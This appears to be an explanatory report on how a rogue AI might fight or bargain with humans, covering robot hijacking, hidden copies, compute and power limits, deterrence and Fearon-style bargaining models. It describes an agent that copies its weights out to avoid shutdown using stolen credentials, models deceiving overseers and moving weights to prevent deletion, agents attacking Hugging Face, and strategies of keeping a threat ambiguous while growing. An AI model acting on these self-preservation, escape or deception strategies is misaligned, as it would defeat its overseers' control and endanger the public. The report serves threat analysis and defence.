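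No AI wages a campaign in this scenario, so it isn't an asymmetric strategy, but it would remove the protection people get from being able to refuse to work for any would-be ruler, human or AI. An occupying army needs local clerks, drivers and engineers, who can strike. If machines did those jobs, an AI that later turned hostile would need much less human cooperation.

The argument depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises several gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a war or a political backlash could slow the process long before people became unnecessary. Companies could also sell competing systems that left people with more control, and customers worried about losing control might prefer them. Labour's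 share of income has also stayed stable through a century of automation, which is another reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to more complex work, whereas AI could compete for that work too.

### Robots

Robots would solve the problem of disloyal helpers, since a machine can't take a bribe or go to the police. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under an AI-enabled attacker's control. Networked computers control robots, so someone who takes over a robot's software also controls its body. A flaw shared by many robots could let an attacker seize them all at once.

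Their worst case is a "robotics insurgency" directed by a state or a misaligned AI. In one example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while others block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the danger area, and the ports handle a third of America's container capacity. There could also be too few trained people to repair the damage if robots had already replaced them.

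The scenario's "millions of robots" in use include self-driving cars, drones and household devices. Vermeer and colleagues don't give a separate figure for general-purpose robots, which can move around freely and handle many kinds of object. They described the market for humanoid robots, the best-known general-purpose type, as still nascent in September 2025, with many of its leading companies in China. They also cite a forecast by the research firm ABI that shipments of mobile robots would reach 2.8 million by 2030, but that category can include robots that only carry boxes around a warehouse.

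What these machines can do matters more than how many there are. A hijacked car or drone is useful for sabotage because it can crash into something, but it can't replace a transformer, install a processor or repair another robot. An AI would need many dexterous machines for those jobs, along with spare parts and places to charge them. It would also have to keep control of the machines after the first attack, when owners would be disconnecting their robots. With today's robots, an AI could probably make a single attack worse but could not replace the people who keep its computers running.

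A robot that takes its instructions over a network is useless to an AI once the robot's owner cuts the connection, but one with enough onboard computing power could run a capable model by itself. Vermeer and colleagues therefore consider robots that combine mobility, dexterity and powerful onboard computing the most dangerous, and suggest that governments might have to ban or closely regulate them in some sensitive places.

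Their other proposals would make hijacking harder or less rewarding. Manufacturers could build robots for specific tasks, limit their speed and strength, and allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. Robots could also carry receivers that let authorised people steer them away from danger or shut them down safely. Some of these measures add risks. For example, a remote shutdown channel gives an intruder something else to attack.

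Such limits would cost money, because the abilities that would make a robot useful to an attacker also make it valuable to its owner. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines, and a company could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to begin before general-purpose robots become common, while their designs are still fairly cheap to change.

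## What makes an AI more or less dangerous than a human adversary?

Governments have long dealt with four kinds of hidden opponent. A guerrilla force lives among people who support or fear it, and usually fights for territory. A terrorist network is smaller and relies on the shock of its attacks. A criminal group wants money and would prefer the state to ignore it. A state intelligence service has more skill and money than the others, and its government protects it but may have to answer for what it does. A rogue AI would share some features with all of them, but treating it as a familiar enemy with better technology could be a mistake.

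### An attacker with four corners

Bollinger and colleagues tested this idea by writing a threat profile of a rogue AI, which they believe is the first formal profile of a non-human attacker. They used the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, a 2013 framework that describes an attack by four corners: the adversary, its capability, the infrastructure it uses and the victim. Analysts can start from any corner they can see, such as a suspicious server, and work towards the others.

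In the main example, an agent inside an AI company learns that a coming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it makes legitimate-looking requests for extra compute and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside servers. It pays for more compute with bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reporting flaws in their software. The adversary is this agent and any copies that share its weights and goals. The agent gathers resources to keep pursuing its goal and does not aim to hurt anyone. Its capability grows with its compute, so money buys it more skilled labour almost at once. Its infrastructure consists of cloud accounts, payment systems and connections to inference providers, and its victims are the owners of the resources it took.

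The model's problems start at the adversary corner, because analysts normally identify a group by mapping its members, contacts and messages, and an AI has no such network. They also infer a group's goals from its ideology or past, but an AI's goals come from training that outsiders may be unable to examine. The model also assumes that a campaign takes weeks or months, but an agent might gather what it needs in hours. Institutional compromise, in which an agent misuses access that an organisation gave it, fits the model even less well, because nobody has broken in, the victim is also the operator, and there may never be an incident to investigate.

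One investigator whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called a rogue AI "a decontextualised threat". When analysts discover a new Russian-backed hacking group, they can use decades of writing about Russia to guess its goals, and they know that budgets, laws and superiors limit it. Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought it was futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, because both use the same devices and channels. He or she advised defenders to treat agents as they would human intruders. The two views are compatible, because the investigator was talking about an attacker's goals and the engineer about the technical traces it leaves.

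Other interviewees expected AI attacks to look unusual because their effort or skill might be out of proportion to their goals. A human attacker has limited time and does the minimum, perhaps renaming a few variables to disguise a program, while an AI might disguise the whole program. It might also use the skill of a state intelligence service on a trivial target. When the profile appeared in June 2026, no confirmed cases existed to test this, but incidents in the following weeks fit it rather well. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw on the way to attacking Hugging Face, apparently just to learn how a program scored their test. An intelligence service would have saved such a flaw for something important. But people had given those agents their trivial goals, so an AI with a larger aim might not show the same mismatch.

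### Breadth, speed and endurance

Human attackers specialise, so they depend on other people. Criminals buy stolen passwords from one group and rent servers from another, and each deal gives the police a seller to question. Guerrillas and terrorists have more trouble finding specialists, because they have to recruit a chemist or a forger who is also willing to risk prison. A single AI model can write the deceptive email, build the malware and extract the data, and if it does all of this itself, it leaves no trail in criminal markets. The evidence that one model can replace several specialists is good for software and writing but much weaker for manual skills, as most of the novices who attempted virus-related laboratory work with AI help still failed.

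AI agents can also work without rest. Interviewees told Bollinger and colleagues about one that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. But being able to run for a long time doesn't mean an agent can finish long tasks. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

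A campaign requires more than an even chance of completing two days' work. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would complete a 40-hour task about 18 per cent of the time and a 160-hour task about 0.1 per cent of the time. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because METR's result was a minimum, newer models have appeared since, and an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. A failed break-in does the campaign little harm, but a message that reveals where the AI's weights are stored can end it. Intelligence services manage operations lasting years because they have supervisors, archives and colleagues who check each other's work. An AI could imitate this by running several copies of itself, although copies of one model may overlook the same things.

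Ordinary use provides little evidence about long unattended work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the median work step of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, one step in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. These durations mostly reflect what programmers ask for. Even the longest run in Anthropic's hacking incidents lasted less than a day and a half, far shorter than any guerrilla war.

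Running many agents at once can make up for some of this. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety and shared their findings in a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents got about four times as far in ten times as many hours, so they were slower per hour, though the last part of a problem is usually the hardest. Their advantage was that nine agents can put in 800 hours in less than four days.

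Speed gives an AI only a limited advantage in this kind of conflict. It would help the AI escape, spread and strike several targets before anyone responded. But when weak sides have won, they have usually done so by prolonging the war, and a long war gives an AI's opponents time to build better models than the one they are fighting.

### How many copies?

The advantage with no human equivalent is copying. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems would not have to be cleverer than people to overpower them, because there could be so many. He imagined a system able to do anything a person can do when working remotely, and took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second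 to run. The compute used for training would then be enough for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time.

A year is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years. The company that trained the system could therefore use the same compute to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky points out that this is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and their number might reach billions.

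The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between two guesses, the compute used to train the model and the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's guess for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure with the same training run would give about 30 million copies. But he notes that her central estimates for both quantities would give more copies than his, because they assume a much larger training run.

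A rough check suggests a far smaller population for models closer to today's. Running a language model with as much compute as was used to train it produces about as much text as it was trained on, give or take a factor of ten. A model with a trillion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. If a very active agent writes 5 million tokens a day, as Bollinger and colleagues assume, the training compute could run agents for a total of 3 million days, or about 8,000 agents for a year. Most of the difference comes from the training run, which is roughly 10,000 times larger in Karnofsky's example.

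Companies already run many AI agents at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, but it greatly understates how many copies of Claude were running because it excludes customer use. The agents it counts could not yet do everything a remote worker can, though.

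Those 30,000 agents worked for Anthropic, on computers that Anthropic controlled. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked some 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would also start out on their developer's computers. His estimate therefore describes what a developer could run, or what an AI could run if it secretly controlled the developer's data centres. An escaped AI would have to find its own computers. Renting one A100 for each of 300 million copies, at the $24 a day that a small Qwen model costs, would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. Sharing hardware would reduce that, but even a hundredth of it is far more than the fraud income that METR estimated.

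Copying would still help a population of only a few hundred AIs. A guerrilla force needs years to replace an experienced commander, and a terrorist network loses its bomb maker's skill when the police arrest him. An AI can start another copy within minutes and give it the lost copy's notes, provided they were saved elsewhere. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent renting access to a commercial model costs about $75 a day. Killing or arresting experienced members has crippled many human groups, but shutting down individual copies would achieve little against an AI. Defenders would have to take away its hardware, money, accounts and hiding places, which take much longer to replace.

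### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems cooperate against people, and he leaves their reasons for doing so to other essays. Human movements find cooperation difficult because their factions quarrel, their members inform on each other, and the secrecy that protects a cell also keeps it from knowing what the others are doing.

Copies of an AI system might cooperate better, because copies with the same weights and instructions would start with the same aims, and each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Bollinger and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues (2026) in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion, and deceived the people overseeing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also organised themselves without instructions to do so. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents exchanging messages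 did not join the attack, even though the agents had the same developer and the same kind of task.

Copies of a model with the same weights don't necessarily share a purpose. One copy can answer a bank's customers while another looks for flaws in the bank's software, each mostly doing what its operator asks. Copies also build up different records as they work. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) extends research on AI deception from agents that deceive their users to agents that deceive each other, and treats other agents as possible "targets, threats, or allies". In one incident outside the laboratory, collected by the Loss of Control Observatory, a model got round a restriction by deceiving another model.

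Cohesion may also depend on what a model identifies with. It might identify with its weights, its model family, its goal or its preferences, all of which many copies can share, or with the single running instance (*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, 2026). The study's tests include telling a model about an identical deployment, asking whether that deployment is itself, and asking whether it would accept replacement by another self. The claim that losing copies does an AI little harm assumes that each copy accepts its own loss. But a copy that identified only with its own instance would have something to bargain for if the police found it, much like an arrested gang member.

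Critics of Karnofsky's argument think separate ownership would keep AI systems apart. A company wants its AI to serve the company, and will use other AI systems to check that it does. An AI at one firm can't inspect an AI at another, so the two would need a way to trust each other before they could plot. Karnofsky suggests they could open email accounts and write to each other. But then an investigator could open an account too, pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. More generally, any technique that let AI systems verify each other's intentions would probably help their overseers verify them too.

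This is a good argument against expecting a general uprising of the world's AI systems. It gives less reason to trust oversight, because companies in a hurry may oversee their systems badly, and a monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches might cooperate with the agent or miss the same problems. It also has little bearing on copies started by an escaped AI, which would have no other owner and would be the most likely to cooperate. But an escaped AI could afford relatively few copies. The millions that would make Karnofsky's scenario dangerous would belong to many different companies, whose differing instructions and monitors would make it harder for them to act together.

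### Chips, electricity and people

Cold Takes answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that people on Earth would be right to worry if a huge population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. The comparison leaves out a serious weakness, because people on another planet would have their own power stations. A rogue AI's computers stand on its opponents' territory, run on its opponents' electricity and depend on human technicians to replace failed parts. Unlike guerrillas, who can fight for months without electricity, an AI stops as soon as its power is cut.

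How easily an AI could hide depends on how much hardware it needs. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and 72 or more in some designs. One such processor, the H100, draws up to 700 watts, so sixteen of them use about 11 kilowatts before cooling, as much as about nine American homes. An AI could hide that in a warehouse. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be much harder to hide. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, enough for ten of his copies, so the whole population would need 30 million H100s and around 21 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips will reduce these requirements, but a population anywhere near that size could survive only if nobody was willing or able to turn it off.

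AI systems lack a refuge, but Karnofsky thinks they could create one by establishing a "headquarters", a site that people officially own and that becomes dangerous enough for states to hesitate before attacking it. An AI that tried this would depend for years on human allies who might betray it. A shortage of spare parts would take longer to matter, because a hidden site could run for some time on a stock of used processors. But only a few companies can make new ones, and all of them need a working industrial economy.

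Having so little physical presence makes an AI harder to capture than a human adversary. Police can seize a machine it runs on, but they may not know whether copies are still running elsewhere. With a terrorist cell, they have at least a rough idea of how many people they are looking for.

### An opponent with a known design

Detectives investigating a bombing may need months to learn who trained the bomber, whereas an escaped commercial model has a developer that employs the staff who built it and has records of how they did so. Bollinger and colleagues expect that investigators could trace a model to its developer at first, but that this would become harder once the AI had acquired its own infrastructure. It would be hardest for an open-weight model that somebody has altered, because investigators could trace it only to a file that anyone could have downloaded.

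Defenders may be unable to interview a rogue AI, but in one sense they could study it much better than a human adversary. The developer would have the same weights and could rerun the model's decisions as often as it liked, which police cannot do with a terrorist's. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in are an early example. With enough runs, defenders might learn which kinds of server the model tends to choose, what it overlooks when it hides, and which messages make it stop.

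The laboratory copy would be an imperfect guide to the escaped AI, which would have memories and instructions its pursuers had never seen and might have retrained itself. The copy might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. Developers can't fully explain how their models reach decisions, so experiments on the copy would show what the model tends to do but often not why. Still, people fighting a human adversary have nothing comparable, except perhaps a defector.

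AI copies that think alike also fail in the same ways. Suppose a group has fifty hiding places and a search method has a 90 per cent chance of finding any one of them. If the hiding places are all different, as those of fifty human cells might be, and the method works or fails on each independently, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one survives. If fifty copies all hide in the same way, the method finds all of them or none, so the chance that any survives is only 10 per cent. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, because they would be on different machines with different owners. They could retrain themselves to be less alike, but that would weaken the main reason for expecting them to stay loyal to each other.

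The similarity between copies of an AI can also help the attacker. When one copy finds a trick that works, every other copy can use it the same day, while defenders have to persuade thousands of organisations to install a fix.

### Who has more to lose?

A rogue AI would start without a political base, so it would have to buy, steal or do without the kind of help that villagers give guerrillas. This is less of a disadvantage relative to a criminal gang or an apocalyptic cult, since neither needs much public support. An AI might gain sympathisers over time. Karnofsky takes seriously the idea that AI systems may deserve rights, and some people who believe this might object to destroying one.

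A bigger difference is how much the stronger side has at stake. The colonial powers in Mack's account were fighting a limited war against insurgents for whom it was total. If governments believed that a rogue AI could kill or subjugate their populations, the war would be total for them as well. It would be fought in their own country, so they would have nowhere to withdraw to.

A state that believed a rogue AI threatened its survival would probably accept losses that no government would accept in a distant colony. The Boer War is a closer parallel than Vietnam, because Britain thought its empire was at stake and fought on until it won. If people facing a rogue AI felt the same way, trying to outlast their patience would be unlikely to work. The AI would have to disable its opponents quickly, deter them with a threat they dared not test, or grow until it was no longer the weaker side. All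 of these take much more ability than staying hidden.

But the reversal depends on what governments believe, and an AI could influence that. A few hundred copies funding themselves through invoice fraud would look like another criminal gang, which states tolerate. Karnofsky expects that the nature of the threat could remain ambiguous even after people knew AI systems had a base and were gathering resources. Governments would then be fighting a limited war against an opponent that might be fighting a total one, which is the situation Mack described. An AI that kept its attacks small enough to preserve this ambiguity would have trouble winning anything through them, but it could use the time to grow.

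High stakes do not make a decision easy. A government fighting a rogue AI might have to switch off computers that its own banks, hospitals and army depend on, so both fighting and waiting could be ruinous. France, by contrast, could end its losses in Algeria by withdrawing. The choice becomes harder as an economy relies more on AI.

It is also uncertain what an AI would stand to lose. Algerians endured terrible losses because they and their children would have to live with the outcome. If an AI's weights are on a public website, destroying every running copy does not erase the model. An AI that identified with its weights might therefore see little point in defending any particular location, or it might be impossible to wear down because no loss would seem final.

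In the table, evidence counts as strong if tests or real events show the property directly, moderate if they show part of it, and weak if the case rests mainly on reasoning or analogy.

| Property | Effect on danger | Human comparison | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Raises it, within the limits of income and hardware | Guerrillas and intelligence services take years to train a replacement | Strong for making copies, weak for very large rogue populations |
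| Speed | Raises it most in the first hours or days | Human campaigns usually take weeks or months | Strong in tests, weak for long campaigns |
| Breadth of expertise | Raises it | Criminals buy skills from one another, and terrorists struggle to recruit specialists | Strong for software and writing, weak for manual work |
| Work without fatigue | Raises it somewhat | People need sleep, though an intelligence service can work in shifts | Moderate: recorded runs last hours or days |
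| Losses that cost little | Raises it | Arrests can cripple a terrorist network | Moderate: replacing a copy is easy, but its hiding place and accounts are harder to replace |
| Cohesion among copies | Raises it if it lasts | All four human adversaries suffer from informers or rivalries | Weak, with evidence on both sides |
| Dependence on chips, electricity and upkeep | Lowers it, especially for large populations | Guerrillas can fight without electricity | Strong |
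| Little physical presence | Lowers it overall, but makes the AI harder to arrest | Guerrillas and terrorists can carry out their own attacks | Strong for today's robots |
| Traceable developer | Lowers it at first | Police often have to identify a group from nothing | Moderate |
| Weights that defenders can study | Lowers it if defenders have the same weights | A defector is the nearest equivalent | Moderate: Anthropic has replayed a real incident |
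| Flaws shared by every copy | Lowers it once defenders find one | Human cells differ in their habits | Weak |
| Unreliability over long tasks | Lowers it, though less each year | Intelligence services run operations for years | Moderate: the best models have outgrown the tests |
| No political base | Lowers it | Guerrillas need popular support, while criminals largely do without it | Moderate |
| High stakes for states | Lowers it once governments recognise the threat | Colonial powers could afford to lose | Weak: an argument from history |

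## Could an AI adversary be deterred or bargained with?

Most conflicts between states never become wars, because the two sides deter each other or reach a deal. If deterrence or bargaining worked on a rogue AI, governments could be fairly safe without finding every copy of it.

Deterrence comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker afterwards, as nuclear powers do. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. For example, criminals have little reason to lock a company's computers for ransom if the company has good backups. Punishment requires attribution (establishing who or what carried out the attack) and something to punish. Denial requires neither, since backups work just as well against an unknown attacker.

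### What could an AI lose?

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Deterrence works only if an opponent notices a threat, weighs the costs and changes its behaviour, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI would do this. They think economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computers or energy.

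That argument applies to deterrence by punishment but not to deterrence by denial. It is also hard to reconcile with their description of the AI as "self-preserving", since a system that tries to preserve itself presumably has something to lose. Losing one copy would do it little harm, and losing compute would do it more. Most importantly, an AI that pursues a goal can lose the chance to achieve it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that no system can achieve its goal after somebody has shut it down or erased the goal.

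Almost any goal-directed AI has something to lose, but that alone doesn't mean it can be deterred. Suppose an AI values complete success at 100, destruction at 0 and a quiet existence on a few servers at 30. An attack with a 40 per cent chance of success is worth 40 to it, so it attacks. If better defences cut the chance to 25 per cent, the attack is worth only 25 and the AI stays quiet. Threatening a harsher punishment would achieve nothing, because the AI already expects destruction if it fails. And if the government plans to destroy it whatever it does, staying quiet is also worth 0, so the AI would attack even with a 1 per cent chance of success.

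Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the threat of punishment would do little to deter AI systems under current law. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer that finds the AI has the wrong goals will shut it down or retrain it. Fines and criminal penalties add nothing to that threat. To deter an AI by punishment, a government would have to let it keep something as long as it behaved, and the AI would have to believe that the government would do so.

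Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways to make an attack less attractive to an AI. A system for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI might be a deterrent even if it had only a fair chance of working. More drastically, governments could build a "dead hand", a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein expect this to hurt an AI far more than people, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. They offer these ideas only as sketches. A dead hand would be an attractive target for saboteurs, and a small rogue AI running on second-hand processors might not be affected for years.

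Deterrence and bargaining depend on the AI planning ahead and reading its situation correctly. A system that explains away evidence, as Mythos 5 did during its break-in, might explain away a threat too. Denial is more reliable against such a system, because a repaired server stops an intruder whether or not it understands its situation.

### A share that both sides prefer to war

Bargaining goes further than deterrence because each side gets something. The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that a peaceful settlement that would suit both states exists under very broad conditions. The puzzle is therefore why rational states sometimes fail to reach one, whereas many scholars had thought that they fought because no such settlement existed.

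In a simple model of conflict, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p. Fighting also leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b, whoever wins. A therefore expects p − a from war, and B expects 1 − p − b.

If they divide the prize peacefully and A takes a share x, A prefers this to war when x is more than p − a. B keeps 1 − x and prefers this to war when x is less than p + b. Both therefore prefer any x between p − a and p + b to war. This range is a + b wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting.

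Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rogue AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war with humans, and that the winner takes everything in dispute, valued at 1. The AI would lose 0.1 by fighting, and humans would lose 0.3 because they have cities and hospitals that could be destroyed. The AI can then expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from war, and humans can expect 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Both would do at least as well by avoiding war and giving the AI any share from 0.1 to 0.5. If they settled on 0.3, each would be 0.2 better off than if they had fought. The AI might even get a share larger than its 20 per cent chance of winning, because humans have so much to lose in a fight.

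In this model, wars happen mainly because the sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal, but neither problem makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The model can show when peace would be fragile, but it can't forecast a war with an AI.

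In the example, disagreement about the odds can rule out a bargain. If humans think the AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning, they will concede a share of at most 0.5. If the AI thinks its chance is 70 per cent, it will insist on at least 0.6, so no share satisfies both.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects humans and AI to be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons may not harm software. The two sides might analyse the same evidence differently, and both would have reason to bluff. Some officials might not even consider bargaining, because they see the AI as a tool that couldn't win.

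A developer could reduce, but not eliminate, uncertainty about the AI's strength by testing its own copy of the model. The AI could hardly prove its strength without revealing secrets it would need in a fight.

### When one side is getting stronger

Even if both sides agree on their current odds of winning a war, a deal can fail because those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize worth 1, and humans make the offers. If the two sides fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes, and each side suffers the losses of war only once.

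With the same numbers as before, humans expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3 from fighting now, and the AI expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If humans keep the peace, they can take the whole first prize, which the AI accepts because it expects to be stronger later. Suppose the AI's chance of winning then rises to 70 per cent. It could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting in the second period, so humans have to offer it at least that much and can keep up to 0.4. Peace therefore gives humans up to 1.4 in total, slightly more than war would. If the AI's chance will instead rise to 90 per cent, humans can keep only 0.2 in the second period, for a total of 1.2, and they do better by attacking first.

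| AI's later chance of winning | Share humans must offer it later | Humans' best total from peace | Humans' total from fighting now | Better for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | No difference |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | War |

Both sides would do better than in the last row's war if the AI could commit to taking only 0.5 in the second period. Humans would then get 1.5 and the AI 0.5. But once the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could demand 0.8, and nobody could make it keep its promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

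Small changes in the costs can determine whether humans attack. If a war would cost humans 0.45 instead of 0.3, perhaps because their economy had come to depend on AI, fighting now would bring them only 1.15. They would then keep the peace even in the last row, and the AI could grow undisturbed. But peace may have costs too. *Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) includes them among the reasons that rational opponents fight. In the first row, humans would prefer to attack if guarding against the AI cost them more than 0.1.

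Goldstein gives historical examples of the same logic. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. He expects AI to shift the balance of power faster than in either case. More data and computing power make models predictably better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own development. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because gradual change gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain.

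An AI could follow the same reasoning and attack before humans did. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that other thinkers have neglected the danger that an AI might deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

A rogue AI may instead grow weaker relative to humans, because the AI systems that people control would probably improve faster. This would reverse Goldstein's problem, giving the AI a reason to act before its chances disappear. Suppose its chance of winning will fall from 20 per cent to zero. Humans will have no need to give it anything in the second period, so it will insist on 0.3 in the first, which is what it expects from fighting. That would still be a good deal for humans, who would keep 1.7 of the total of 2. But they would have to give the AI something they could not take back later,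 which a government would find very hard to do for a hostile AI.

### Bargains over power itself

Some concessions change the balance of power as soon as one side makes them. Goldstein's human example is the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage that would affect every later negotiation. His AI examples are the off-switch and the right to self-improve. An AI that lets people install a working off-switch will be weaker in every future dispute, and so will people if they let the AI improve itself even a little. Compromise doesn't solve the problem, because even a limited right to self-improve shifts some power to the AI.

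He also worries that a war with an AI would be hard to keep limited. Human enemies often stop at a river, spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons without a formal agreement. Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. They usually depend on some symmetry, since a country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect to lose its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

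Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry between humans and AI systems. Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or either side could publish a list pairing each human city with a computer cluster that the AI would lose if it destroyed that city. These ideas suit an AI that is already powerful enough to operate openly. A few hundred hidden copies that depend on concealment to survive would have to reveal themselves to claim a territory.

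His other proposals are meant to prevent the shift in power. They include limits on how fast AI abilities grow and on using AI to improve AI. In the example above, peace holds as long as the AI's later chance of winning stays below 80 per cent. Governments could enforce such limits more easily on companies than on an escaped AI, but a rogue AI would also grow more slowly if it could not steal better models.

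### Trade instead of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein look for a deal that doesn't depend on anyone's promise to stay peaceful. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The payoff numbers in the game only illustrate how each side ranks the outcomes.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
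|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans could try to avoid conflict by promising not to delete the AI or change its goals. Salib and Goldstein doubt this would work, because humans would lose something by keeping the promise and the AI would expect them to break it. The promise also works only for some payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience as good for the AI as fighting. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

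A contract not to fight would be unenforceable if the AI broke it and won, because there would be no court left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then continue to make similar exchanges. To make this possible, the law would let AI systems sign contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them, as corporations can. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than either could get by attacking.

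Evidence suggests that trade makes conflict between people less likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings may not apply to AI systems that can copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years, since none of the traders studied could do either.

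Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic also leaves out discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than present ones. They say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If the first exchange is worth 3 and each one after it is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. Fear of attack also reduces the value of later exchanges, since any exchange might be the last.

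Trading is better than attacking only if the discount on future gains and the fear of being attacked add up to less than 0.06 per cent per exchange. With one exchange a day, that limit is about 20 per cent a year, which two nervous rivals might well exceed. They would be comfortably below the per-exchange limit if they made thousands of equally valuable exchanges a day. The model also fixes the reward for attacking at 5,000 whenever the attack comes, although years of trade would presumably leave more to seize.

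Trade doesn't need to achieve this much to be useful. In the two-period example, humans preferred war to peace by only 0.1 when the AI's chance was about to reach 90 per cent, so any trade worth more than that to them would have prevented war, provided the AI also preferred peace. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with contract rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because each side's best response to an expected attack is to attack as well.

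Their proposal also applies mainly to AI systems that have not escaped. An AI that could earn computing time legally would have less reason to escape and support itself through fraud. One that had already escaped would have to reveal itself to accept the offer, so governments would have to add some kind of amnesty.

### Who would keep the promise?

These models treat the AI as a single player with definite goals that humans can work out. Officials facing a real rogue AI might have no idea what its goals were. If the AI had modest aims, such as running one long calculation, humans might have to give up little to reach a deal, because a small guaranteed share of resources would suit it better than a risky fight for everything. They would have to give up much more to satisfy an AI that wanted unlimited resources. Either kind of AI would have reason to describe its aims in whatever way got it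 the better offer.
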